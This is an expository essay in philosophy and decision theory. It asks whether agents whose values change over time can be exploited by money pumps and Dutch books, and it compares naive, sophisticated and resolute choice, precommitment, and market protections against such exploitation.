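# Time-inconsistency from changing values: can an agent rationally follow a sequence of steps that its earlier self would reject?

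## What it means for values to change between choices

An agent is time-inconsistent when the plan she ranks first today will no longer rank first for her when the time comes to carry it out. Impatience can cause this conflict between her plan and her later preference, and so can a change in her values. A change in values makes the conflict harder to judge, because the later self may stand by her choice and regard the earlier plan as the mistake.

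*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes someone who has been working all morning and, at one o'clock, wants to spend five minutes on social media. She would rather stay off altogether than lose half an hour to it. But once she logs on, she wants to stay for half an hour, and she does. When she logs off, she again thinks staying off would have been better. Each of her two choices matched her preferences at the time, but together they led to the outcome she ranked last at one o'clock.

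The same pattern occurs when more is at stake than half an hour online. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person who values self-direction joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always adopt their colleagues' more conformist values. Some years later, this person may willingly do things they would have refused to do as a recruit.

Decision theorists and moral philosophers ask three questions about agents whose values change between choices. The first is whether other people can exploit them. The second is how much these agents can achieve by foreseeing the change, by restricting their later options in advance, or by keeping to a plan. The third arises when the steps add up to something the agent would refuse to do all at once. Does the change of values along the way answer that objection, or must the agent still defend the combined action, that is, the whole sequence taken as a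 single act?

### Preferences, utility and value change

An agent prefers A to B, written A > B, if she wants A more than B. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If they are transitive and cover every pair of outcomes, she can rank the outcomes from best to worst. This ranking can be represented by a utility function U, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that U(A) is greater than U(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. If she knows what each option will lead to, only the order of the numbers matters. If she knows only the probabilities of the outcomes, she evaluates an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, so the distances between the numbers matter too.

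A value change is a change in what an agent ultimately cares about, not in her beliefs about how to get it. Someone might take an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. If the forecast improves, she leaves the umbrella at home because her beliefs have changed, but she wants to stay dry as much as before. To tell the two kinds of change apart, one can ask whether an agent's old values and new information would together justify her new preference. If they would, her values may well be unchanged.

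News can also change a person's values outright. Pettigrew mentions people who come to care about different things after being diagnosed with a serious illness, perhaps because of the shock. Their new values need not follow from their old values and the diagnosis, so the diagnosis can cause the change without being a reason for it that their earlier selves would have recognised.

Economists often use the term "changing utility functions" more loosely. According to Shefrin (2025), they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time, as when someone puts a task off until tomorrow and then puts it off again the next day. Some of this behaviour involves a change in ultimate values, but some of it probably does not.

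### A fixed taste in new circumstances

A person's choices can also change because the world or her own body has changed, even though her tastes have not. Pettigrew imagines someone who at twenty prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train and at ninety prefers the train. Perhaps she has always wanted whichever ride gives her more physical pleasure. The rollercoaster gives her a rush of adrenaline at twenty but makes her feel sick and faint at ninety.

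In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as stable over time and the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including the implicit prices of things that aren't sold in markets.

People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a growing taste. Stigler and Becker suppose instead that the listener has a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation she enjoys and Z is everything else. She produces M from listening time and skill, and past listening builds up the skill. As her skill grows, she needs less listening time to produce the same appreciation, so she consumes more of it even though her tastes haven't changed.

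Heroin works the other way round in their model. The user wants euphoria, but each use reduces her stock of "euphoric capital", so the same euphoria later takes more heroin. She ends up with less euphoria. If her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that she cuts back on it only a little as it takes more heroin to produce, she also uses more of the drug.

Stigler and Becker add in a footnote that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply that people do not discount the future at all. If every apparent value change were compatible with stable preferences, all of an agent's selves would rank the possible outcomes in the same way, and no later self would have reason to abandon an earlier self's plan unless she learned something new.

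Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis that tastes never change "does not permit of direct proof", and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it helps to explain. That is a fair way to choose an economic model but a poor way to find out whether somebody's values have changed, because a model with fixed tastes may fit her behaviour even if they have. A drug that acts on the brain could easily alter what the user wants as well as how hard it is for her to achieve euphoria. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who now prefers friends and volunteer work to raising a child, but who would prefer raising the child after adopting one. The rollercoaster rider wanted one easily named thing throughout, but it is hard to name anything that would lead this person to want not to be a parent before the adoption and to want to be one afterwards. "Fulfilment" looks like a label for whatever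 she happens to want at the time.

The thesis is still worth keeping as a check on hasty diagnosis, since some supposed changes of value do turn out to be rollercoasters.

### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent whose preferences never change can also end up worse off after a series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised 2025) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He owns a C and has $100. He pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He now has the computer he began with and $97. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves him with less than if he had refused them all.

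The encyclopedia retells a more elaborate case, Warren Quinn's "self-torturer." A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each passing slightly more current through his body than the one below. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at each one he prefers to take the money and move up. Yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, where he would be very rich and in agony. If he follows his preference each week, he eventually reaches a setting he finds unacceptable.

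An observer who sees someone choose A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday cannot tell whether she has circular preferences or has changed her mind. Alex, whose preferences are circular, has no best option even on Monday morning, so one can tell him to sort out his ranking. An agent whose values change may have an orderly ranking every day. The conflict is only between rankings from different days, so making any one day's ranking more orderly will not remove it.

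### How values change

Pettigrew sorts value changes by their pace, by how long they last and by what brings them about.

| Example from Pettigrew | Pace | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics that drift from left to right with age | gradual | lasting | nothing in particular |
| New priorities after a diagnosis of serious illness | abrupt | lasting | an outside event |
| A new parent who comes to value family time over friends and charity work | abrupt | lasting | the agent's own choice |
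| A police recruit who takes on colleagues' values | gradual | lasting | the agent's own choice |
| A gambler who will risk far more once seated at the poker table | abrupt | brief | the agent's own choice |

The cause of the change determines what the agent can do about it. The gambler can stay away from the table and the recruit can choose another career, but nobody can avoid growing older. How long the change lasts has more influence on which self onlookers favor. As Pettigrew observes, people readily favor the one o'clock self over the self who is online, perhaps because the online preference disappears within half an hour and the old one returns. When the new values last, the later self may have most of a lifetime ahead of her, and it is much less clear that the earlier self should decide.

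### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree sets out a series of choices in order. Each point where the branches divide is a choice, each branch is an option, and the right-hand ends are the outcomes. The social media case looks like this:

```
1:00 pm --- log on --------- 1:05 pm --- log off ---> five minutes
   |                            |
   |                            +------- stay on ---> thirty minutes
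   |
   +------- stay off ------------------------------> no time online
```

The tree shows what the agent can do but not what she wants, which depends on the time and, at 1:05, on whether she has logged on.

| Time | Her ranking if she logs on |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | five minutes > none > thirty |
| 1:05 pm | thirty > five minutes > none |
| 1:31 pm | five minutes > none > thirty |

If she never logs on, she keeps the one o'clock ranking throughout. Her own first step brings about the change.

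To solve the tree by backward induction, we start with the last choice and work towards the first. If she logs on, at 1:05 she will prefer thirty minutes to five, so she will stay on. We can therefore replace the 1:05 choice in the tree with its outcome, thirty minutes. This leaves her a choice at one o'clock between thirty minutes and none. At that time she prefers none, so she stays off.

### Ways of choosing when values will change

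An agent who reasons like this makes a sophisticated choice, which means she predicts what her later selves will choose and picks the best step given that prediction. A wrong prediction can lead to a bad choice. If she wrongly expects to log off at 1:05, she will log on. A naive chooser doesn't predict her later choices. She sees that the best plan by her present ranking is to log on and then log off, so she logs on without considering whether her later self will log off, and she ends up with thirty minutes.

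Precommitment means acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive. Pettigrew adds an earlier choice to the tree, at 12:59, when the agent can install an app that will log her off after five minutes. If she installs it, she will get five minutes online, less the cost of the app. If she does not, she will foresee that she would not log off after five minutes, and so will stay offline. She should therefore install the app if she prefers five minutes online, even after its cost, to no time online. She still works backwards through the tree, but installing the app removes the later option of staying online longer.

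A resolute chooser plans to log on and then log off. By 1:05 she would rather stay, but she logs off without needing an app, because that was her plan. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is rational, or even possible for someone who now prefers to stay.

Much of that dispute is about separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on past plans or forgone options. If separability holds, she should stay on at 1:05, because that is what she would choose if the part of the tree that begins there were a fresh problem, with the same ranking but no history. Naive and sophisticated choosers both conform to separability at 1:05, but the resolute chooser does not, because her earlier plan affects her choice.

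Most of these ideas go back to the economist Robert Strotz. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) considers a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over his life and is free to reconsider his plan. Strotz found that the consumer generally would not keep to his original plan, even if everything turned out as he had expected, because the weight he gives to a pleasure may depend on how far off it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes. Strotz called a consumer who fails to notice this a "spendthrift". One who notices can precommit, or he can use what Strotz called consistent planning and choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz assumed something close to separability, in that he denied that it is rational to obey a plan merely because it was the best one at an earlier date.

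Hammond (1976), in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*, applied the distinction between naive and sophisticated choice to the theory of changing tastes. In later work, economists often treat the sophisticated agent's selves as players in a game. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, describe consistent planning as an equilibrium of that game, in which no self could do better by acting differently on its turn, given how the later selves will act.

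The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the chapter *Connections*, McClennen (1990) describes it as a solution to "a very specific problem", that of someone whose way of evaluating options does not fit expected utility theory. Such a person can come into conflict with her own plans even though her values never change. Applying resolute choice to an agent whose values do change needs a separate defence, because her later self may no longer care about the plan's purpose.

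### Losing by one self's values and losing by all of them

The naive chooser got the outcome she ranked last at 1:00 and at 1:31, but she ranked it first at 1:05, when she made the second choice. To call the result a failure, one has to explain why her ranking at 1:00 should count for more. Most people will grant that it does, without much argument, when the choice is about half an hour of social media. They may not grant it for the police officer or the new parent, and the later self can fairly reply that calling the result a failure assumes the values she has given up.

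Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and that comparing gains and losses between them is as hard as comparing them between people. He pictured a family of brothers in which the eldest always divides the income of an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next one takes over. Each has his own idea of a fair division, and there is no neutral brother to consult. One can accept this point without believing that a person is literally many people. Similarly, He and Zhou argue that there is no common standard for ranking naive, precommitted and sophisticated agents. They cite a finding by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin that a sophisticated agent can do worse in the long run than a naive one, because she is more prone to take an immediate reward too early.

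We don't have to decide which self counts for more when the agent suffers a unanimous loss, meaning an outcome that all her selves rank below another that her choices could have reached. Alex's $97 is the simplest kind of example, because he has only one ranking and would rather have the same computer and $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who cannot judge either obeying God or saving his son to be better. Abraham sets out for the mountain to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at its foot. Each decision is defensible, but he can see, even if his values never changed, that turning back is clearly worse than never setting out, because he has already damaged his son's trust.

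In the social media case, the test surprisingly counts against the sophisticated chooser and not the naive one. The naive chooser's thirty minutes online are not a unanimous loss, since her 1:05 self likes them best. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would stay on too long, so she never logs on. But every self, including the one she would have become by logging on, ranks no time online below five minutes. She can reply that five minutes was never really available, because she would not have logged off. A defender of resolute choice will answer that she could have logged off, and that she missed out on the five minutes because she refused to rely on herself.

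A clever trader might try to bring about a unanimous loss. Selves who disagree about nearly everything else may still all prefer more money to less, so each of them loses if a series of trades leaves the agent with goods she could have had anyway and less money. Philosophers disagree about how much such a loss would prove. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) treats arguments of this type as conditional advice. On this reading, an agent who wants to allow some disunity in her decisions without being exploited had better meet certain constraints, but the threat of exploitation does not show that breaking them is irrational in itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi goes further and denies that the arguments have any force when they combine choices made at different times.

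## A trader whose preference reverses: can she be exploited?

Imagine a trader who can own one of two vouchers. On Friday, voucher A will send a donation to a museum, and voucher B will send the same amount to an animal shelter. On Monday she cares more about the museum and values A at $10 more than B. By Tuesday she cares more about the shelter and values B at $10 more than A, though she has learned nothing new about either charity. Neither voucher does anything before Friday, so she gains nothing by holding one overnight.

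### A round trip that foresight prevents

She starts with B. On Monday a dealer offers her A in exchange for B and $1, and she accepts. On Tuesday he offers her B in exchange for A and $1, and she accepts again. She now has B again and $2 less than she started with.

We can rate the outcomes for each self by counting the voucher she likes less that day as worth nothing and the other as worth $10, then subtracting whatever she has paid.

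| Outcome | Value to her on Monday | Value to her on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| B, nothing paid | $0 | $10 |
| A, $1 paid | $9 | −$1 |
| B, $2 paid | −$2 | $8 |

The trader pays $2 and ends up with B, which she could have had for nothing by refusing to trade. Both her earlier and later selves would rather have B for nothing than for $2, so the round trip is a loss by both selves' standards.

A naive trader loses $2 to the dealer because she buys A on Monday planning to keep it. A sophisticated trader first predicts what she will do on Tuesday. If she holds A then, she will pay $1 to get B back. Buying A on Monday would therefore leave her with B and $2 poorer, so she turns the dealer down. On Monday she would like the museum to get the donation, but she can't bring that about while she is free to trade back on Tuesday.

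The dealer gains nothing by persisting. If he repeats Monday's offer on Tuesday, she no longer wants A.

### Selling her a cancellation

Suppose instead that she starts with A. She knows that on Tuesday the dealer will offer her B in exchange for A and $1, and that she will accept. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's trade if she pays him $2.

```
Monday --- buy the cancellation --------------------> A, $2 paid
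   |
   +------ decline --- Tuesday --- swap ------------> B, $1 paid
                          |
                          +------- keep A ----------> A, nothing paid
```

| Outcome | Value to her on Monday | Value to her on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| A, nothing paid | $10 | $0 |
| A, $2 paid | $8 | −$2 |
| B, $1 paid | −$1 | $9 |

If she declines to buy the cancellation, she will swap on Tuesday, an outcome she values at −$1 on Monday. She values buying the cancellation at $8, so she buys it. She ends up with voucher A, which she already had, and $2 less. Both of her selves would rather have kept A without paying.

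This time she loses the money because she foresees that her preference will change. A naive trader would expect to keep A on Tuesday, so she would see no reason to pay for a cancellation. She would then swap and end up with B, which is worse than A by Monday's values but the best outcome by Tuesday's, so she would avoid an outcome that is worse by both days' values.

The dealer could charge much more than $2. On Monday, keeping A is worth $11 more to her than ending up with B, counting the dollar she would pay for the swap, so she will accept any price below $11. She also has reason to believe he'll go through with Tuesday's offer if she refuses, because the swap earns him a dollar if he doesn't care which voucher he holds.

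The trader who pays $2 to keep what she already has is doing much the same as someone who buys an app to log her off social media after five minutes. All of that person's selves would rather have five minutes online without paying for the app, and she could have had that by logging off herself. If the trader must be irrational because all her selves prefer an outcome she could have had, then so must nearly everyone who pays for precommitment.

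The trader has a complaint against the dealer that the app's buyer doesn't have against the app's maker. The dealer created the temptation that he charges her to remove. He can charge for this only because she has no free way to bind herself. If she could hand in voucher A on Monday and make the donation final, his cancellation would be worth nothing to her.

### The two selves as players in a game

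We can picture the trader's Monday self and Tuesday self as two people with a joint bank account. The Monday self moves first. She can either trust the Tuesday self with the voucher or pay $2 to put it out of the Tuesday self's reach. If she trusts the Tuesday self, who then keeps A, both do better than if she had paid. But the Tuesday self does better still by swapping, and the Monday self can foresee this, so she pays.

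Game theorists call this a trust game. A promise from Tuesday's player to keep A would not help, because she gains by breaking it once Monday's player has relied on it. Both players reason correctly about their own interests, yet another available outcome would have been better for both.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, makes a similar comparison to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. He adapts Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a fervent leftist who knows he will be an equally fervent rightist in middle age. The nobleman will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two donations would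 cancel each other out, so both selves would rather make neither than both. Yet each self prefers to make his own donation, whatever the other does. They therefore give away the whole inheritance and achieve nothing, even though no dealer is exploiting them.

The trader's problem is a little easier to solve than the nobleman's. If she were sure on Monday that she would keep A on Tuesday, she would have no reason to buy the cancellation. But the young nobleman would sign the contract even if he were sure that his older self would give nothing to the right.

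### What pumps against circular preferences assume

Philosophers have worked out money pumps in most detail for agents whose preferences are cyclic and never change. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers assistant to full, because the assistant professorship pays a lot more.

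He has been offered the full professorship. The dean will change the offer to the assistant professorship for $20, then to the associate professorship for another $20, and then back to the full professorship for another $20. Like Alex with his computers, he accepts all three trades if he considers each in isolation, and so pays $60 for the offer he already had.

Foresight helps him too. At the third trade he would give up the associate professorship for the full one. He can see this coming at the second trade, and since he prefers the assistant professorship he already holds to the full one, he will refuse the second trade. The first trade therefore amounts to paying $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, which he is happy to do.

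For a while, many philosophers took this to show that nobody with foresight could fall victim to a money pump. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that exploits even an agent who looks ahead. Suppose the dean repeats any offer the academic refuses, until he has made three offers in all. The academic will accept the last offer, since he prefers the position offered and no more offers will follow. By the same reasoning, refusing an earlier offer would only leave him one step further back in the circle with $20 more. If he refuses the first offer and accepts the other two, he ends up as an associate professor, $40 poorer. If he accepts all three, he ends up as a full professor, $60 poorer, which he prefers. So he accepts all three, knowing that he is paying to return to the position he started in.

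This calculation requires the academic to predict what he would do after refusing an offer that he ought to have accepted. Critics of backward induction ask why he should trust himself to choose rationally after such a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that avoids this problem. The dean first offers to let the academic pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If he refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate professorship at no charge. If he refuses again, the dean will make a final offer of the assistant professorship, also at no charge.

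At the last offer, the academic would choose the assistant professorship over the full professorship. At the offer before that, he would in effect be choosing between associate and assistant, and would choose associate. So at the first offer, his choice is between paying $20 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor, and he pays the $20.

At every point in this pump, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the offers, so the academic never has to assume that he would choose rationally after an irrational choice. The sale of the cancellation to our trader has the same feature. If it were rational for her to decline on Monday, she would reach Tuesday without having made a mistake and would rationally swap A for B. But on Monday she prefers paying $2 to that result, so declining can't be rational.

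Most of Gustafsson's premises fit the trader as well as the academic. Both know in advance which offers are coming, so nobody exploits their ignorance. Both prefer one option to another strongly enough to pay for it. The arguments also assume separability, which means that on Tuesday, for example, the trader will compare A with B and ignore how she got there. Both agents must trust themselves to choose rationally later, although the trader must also predict her later values.

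The money pump assumes that preferences stay the same throughout, which isn't true of this trader, and this affects what the pump can prove. Gustafsson considers the objection that the academic can't secure the full professorship for nothing at the start, because he can't make his later self refuse the offers that would follow. Gustafsson replies that the pump targets the structure of the academic's preferences, not his first choice. The academic can't rely on his later self because his preferences are cyclic.

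That reply doesn't apply to the trader, because her ranking is orderly on each day. She can't rely on herself because her values will change, but losing something through that change doesn't by itself show that the change is irrational.

The academic is also far easier to ruin than the trader. If he keeps the same preferences when each step costs him an extra cent, however much he has already paid, a longer version of the same pump makes him pay over a million dollars in a single transaction. The cancellation can cost the trader at most $11, and each further round trip requires her values to reverse again.

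### Bets against someone who distrusts her later judgment

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen defended a principle he called Reflection, according to which a person's present beliefs should fit the beliefs she expects to have. Let P stand for her probabilities now and P′ for her probabilities at some later time. For any claim H, the principle requires that

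P(H | P′(H) = k) = k.

Under Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, on the supposition that a person will later give a claim H a probability of k, she should give it a probability of k now. Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

In Rabinowicz's example, a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that her probability for H will be 1/2 tomorrow. She suspects that if this happens, it will be because somebody has brainwashed her into doubting H. So today, on the supposition that tomorrow's probability will be 1/2, she gives H a probability of 3/4, which violates Reflection. A bookmaker then offers her three bets.

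| When | Bet | Why it looks fair to her then |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Pay $1, and receive $5 if tomorrow's probability for H is 1/2 | 1/5 × $5 = $1 |
| Today | Pay $15, and receive $20 if H is true, with a full refund if tomorrow's probability isn't 1/2 | 3/4 × $20 = $15 |
| Tomorrow, only if her probability is then 1/2 | Receive $10, and pay $20 if H is true | 1/2 × $20 = $10 |

If her probability does not turn out to be 1/2, the bookmaker refunds the $15 she paid for the bet on H, but she loses her $1 stake on the opening bet. If it does turn out to be 1/2, she makes $4 on the opening bet but loses $5 by selling the bet on H back for $10, so she is again down $1.

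Rabinowicz shows that foreseeing the loss won't protect her from a persistent bookmaker. Suppose he will offer the third bet tomorrow whatever she does today, and that he adds a small bonus to each bet to make it slightly better than fair. She knows that she'll accept the third bet. Refusing the first two today wouldn't prevent that, and she would be turning down two bets that she rates as slightly favorable. She therefore takes all three, knowing that she will lose.

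But it seems sensible to distrust beliefs that brainwashing will give you. Rabinowicz concludes that people can have good grounds for attitudes that leave them open to exploitation, and that their exploitability alone doesn't show that those attitudes are irrational.

There is even less reason to accept a version of Reflection for values, on which the trader should prefer B on Monday because she expects to prefer it on Tuesday. A person often has good reason to defer to her later beliefs, since she will usually have more evidence by then and both selves are trying to get the same facts right. The trader will have no new evidence on Tuesday, so she has no similar reason to defer to her later preference, unless she will then be better placed to see some truth about the worth of museums and shelters.

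### Husbands, wives and later selves

The philosopher David Christensen replied to van Fraassen's argument in 1991 by pointing out that the same bets work against a married couple. In Rabinowicz's version, a husband and wife share their money but make decisions separately. The wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about H, so her probability for H, on the supposition that his is 1/2, is 3/4. The bookmaker sells her the first two bets and, if the husband's probability turns out to be 1/2, makes the third bet with him. The couple lose $1 for certain. But they can disagree about H without either being irrational, and rationality does not require the wife to adopt her husband's opinion.

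Rabinowicz extends the point to preferences. Suppose a wife ranks y above x and x above z, while her husband ranks z above y. A dealer can charge her to trade x for y, charge him to trade y for z, and charge her again to trade z for x, even though neither has circular preferences. We can describe our trader's case in the same way. If the wife preferred the museum and the husband preferred the animals, a dealer could charge her $2 not to offer her husband a swap.

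Hedden goes further and denies that rational requirements ever apply to a sequence of choices. On his view, what a person ought to do depends on her state of mind at the time, and her options are the decisions she can make then. On Monday the trader can decide whether to buy the cancellation, but nothing she decides then can ensure that she turns down a swap on Tuesday. So "decline the cancellation and then keep A" is not one of her options on Monday, and she can't be at fault for not choosing it.

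He concedes that this would change if she could bind her later self and knew it. She could then choose the better sequence on Monday, and would if she were rational. He also warns against inferring that an attitude is irrational because it has bad results. People who overrate their talents tend to be happier and more successful, but that doesn't make it irrational to judge one's talents accurately.

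Hedden can still criticise some traders who make the round trip. If a trader has good evidence on Monday that she'll want B back on Tuesday, and ignores it, she makes a mistake on Monday. The sale of the cancellation is a better test case for norms that hold across time, because the trader there predicts correctly and makes the best choice available to her on each day.

### One bad set of offers

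Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives another reason not to infer irrationality from exploitability. His example is someone who in the morning prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* and in the afternoon prefers one for *In the Heights*, and who pays twice to end up with a ticket he could have had for nothing. Pettigrew points out that this takes a very particular pair of offers. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would do better with those offers. But if the choice had to be made in the morning and could not be changed later, that person would choose *In the Heights*, which is the wrong ticket by the morning values of the person whose preference changes. No steady set of preferences gets better results by that person's standards in every situation.

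Pettigrew contrasts this with incoherent beliefs. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. He'll pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and he'll accept £4 in return for agreeing to pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. He then loses £15 if Andi's height is between five and six feet, and £5 otherwise. He might get lucky on some other bet, but mathematicians have shown that some coherent set of beliefs would do better than his, however tall Andi is, when the results are averaged in a suitable way over all the bets he might face.

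That argument needs a fixed scale for measuring winnings. Someone whose preferences change values the same winnings differently in the morning and in the afternoon, so we can't calculate the average without first choosing which self's preferences to use. The two selves do agree about money, so we can identify one set of trades that both would count as a loss, but this agreement doesn't tell us which preferences would serve the person best overall.

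### Why the trades still look foolish

Paying to swap something and then paying to swap it back looks plainly irrational, which is odd if all this is right. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why it looks irrational without assuming that it is.

He compares two game shows. In one, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. Then you come to prefer skiing, so you take box A and give up the voucher. In the other show, you want a ranch holiday, and there's a five in six chance that it is in box B. You put the voucher there, but the holiday turns out to be in box A, so you take box A and give up the voucher.

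Each contestant could have had the same holiday and $50 more. Doody expects us to find only the first irrational. But the beach-lover's choice was reasonable as long as she thought it no more than 50 per cent likely that her preference would change before she chose a box. She lost a bet about her own preferences, just as the other contestant lost a bet about the boxes.

Doody thinks the two cases differ because the beach-lover could have hidden her bad luck by taking box B, and so passed for someone who had known her own mind all along. The would-be rancher couldn't hide hers, because everybody could see where the ranch was. Doody argues that because human beings depend so much on one another, we have come to want to tell flattering and believable stories about ourselves. We want to look like good teammates, and a good teammate doesn't keep changing her mind. On this view, somebody who exposes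 her own fickleness for no good reason acts against something she wants at that moment, which is irrational even if no norm of rationality holds across time.

This fits the round trip quite well, since on Tuesday the trader could keep A and let everyone think that her values had never changed. It fits the sale of the cancellation less well, because if she buys it she has no chance on Tuesday to hide anything, and if she declines it she shows her change of heart by swapping. If Doody is right, we should find her purchase less foolish than the round trip, and perhaps most people do.

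Doody's explanation is harder to apply to someone who cares only about money, because her round trip looks just as foolish even though she doesn't mind what anyone thinks of her. He replies that we shouldn't entirely trust our intuitions about creatures so unlike ourselves. He may be right, but a defender of norms across time can explain the intuition more simply by saying that it is correct.

### The case for norms that hold across time

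Defenders of such norms have a good answer to Christensen's comparison. Husband and wife can each lead a life without the other, but a person's Monday self can do hardly anything worthwhile without her later selves. She can't learn a language or build a house in a day, and she has no reason to begin if every later self will treat the plan as a stranger's. Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard, among others, have argued that the capacity to form intentions and carry them out is central to being a rational agent. If so, a person who has to pay a dealer to stop her from undoing her own decisions lacks part of that capacity.

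Defenders of Hedden's position can accommodate some of this. They can't accept a rule requiring people to carry out the plans they made yesterday, but they can accept one requiring people to carry out the plans they now believe they made yesterday, since that belief is part of their present state of mind. Rabinowicz also agrees that agents like us need some unity over time, but he denies that we need much. He regards self-control as a useful ability that people have in varying degrees, not as a requirement of rationality.

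The case for norms across time is most convincing when the later self still wants what the plan was for. Someone who wants to speak Spanish, but would rather not study this evening, has a reason of her own to stick to her timetable. The trader's position on Tuesday is different. If she declined the cancellation, she has already saved her $2. Keeping A would now give her nothing that she values, whereas swapping would give her something worth $9. Anyone defending a norm that requires her to keep A would have to explain why she should give that up for a museum she no longer cares about. Advocates of resolute choice have tried to explain this, and their arguments deserve fuller consideration in cases of temptation. Without such an explanation, her vulnerability to the dealer gives her a good reason to look for a cheap way to bind herself, but it does not show that she chose irrationally.

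### When markets protect her

The dealer makes money from the trader partly because she has nobody else to deal with. If many sellers competed and both vouchers had the same market price, she could exchange B for A on Monday and A for B on Tuesday at no cost. No seller could charge her for cancelling Tuesday's offer either, because she could still get the same swap from somebody else.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that, in the competitive economy they describe, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, the stock of goods she starts with. This holds even if her preferences conflict over time, and whatever she believes about her future behavior. They note that a monopolist could exploit the same consumers.

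The theorem depends on its assumptions, which Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out for an economy with three periods. Consumers correctly expect the prices at which they will be able to trade later. Their preferences must also be time-separable, which means that each self's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each period's consumption:

U(c₁, c₂, c₃) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + u₃(c₃).

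Each term rises with consumption, but by less and less. The model allows tastes to change by letting the terms differ from one self to the next.

Time-separability removes one reason for throwing wealth away. If a later self with time-separable preferences has more to spend, she spreads the extra over the remaining periods without cutting back in any of them. So an earlier self can't get more of what she wants by leaving her later self poorer.

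Laibson and Yariv constructed an example in which a consumer whose preferences reverse can be exploited. Her period-one self cares only about consumption in period three. Her period-two self has the utility function ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1/2, every price is 1, and she consumes nothing in period one, then a period-two self who inherits 0.5 units of wealth saves all of it for period three. One who inherits 0.6 units consumes 0.2 in period two and leaves only 0.4. A period-one self with 0.6 units would therefore rather discard 0.1 than pass it all on. She gives up wealth to control her later self, much as the trader does when she buys the cancellation. Laibson and Yariv found market prices and endowments at which a consumer with preferences like these ends up with less than her endowment was worth.

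In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trades are costly, consumers are likely to fall for a Dutch book only if they misjudge their own future behavior. The same is true of the round trip if we treat each $1 payment as a fee, because a trader who foresees her change of mind never makes the first trade.

Selden and Wei found that markets can also protect some consumers whose preferences are not time-separable. They call a consumer's plan effectively consistent if, at all prices and incomes, naive and sophisticated choice lead her to consume the same amounts and a single unchanging utility function can account for those amounts.

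This example builds on a 1968 observation by the economist Robert Pollak. Suppose a consumer has $90 to spend over three periods and every price is $1. At first her utility is ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃, so she plans to spend $30 in each period. In period two her utility becomes 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃, and she divides the remaining $60 into $40 and $20. A sophisticated consumer foresees this but still spends $30 in period one, because leaving $60 is her best choice given that her later self will divide whatever is left two to one. Nobody could tell from her spending alone that her tastes had changed, because someone whose utility had always been 3 ln c₁ + 4 ln c₂ + 2 ln c₃ would also have spent $30, $40 and $20.

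More generally, Selden and Wei show that a plan is effectively consistent if the two selves' utilities have the forms

U⁽¹⁾ = f(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and U⁽²⁾ = h(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃),

where f and h may differ but g must be the same for both. Spending in period one then doesn't depend on later prices or on how the later self will divide what remains, so a consumer who wrongly predicts her later tastes still spends the right amount. They also identify a second family of utility functions with the same result. If every consumer belongs to one of these families and correctly expects future prices, the economy has a competitive equilibrium in which nobody falls victim to a Dutch book.

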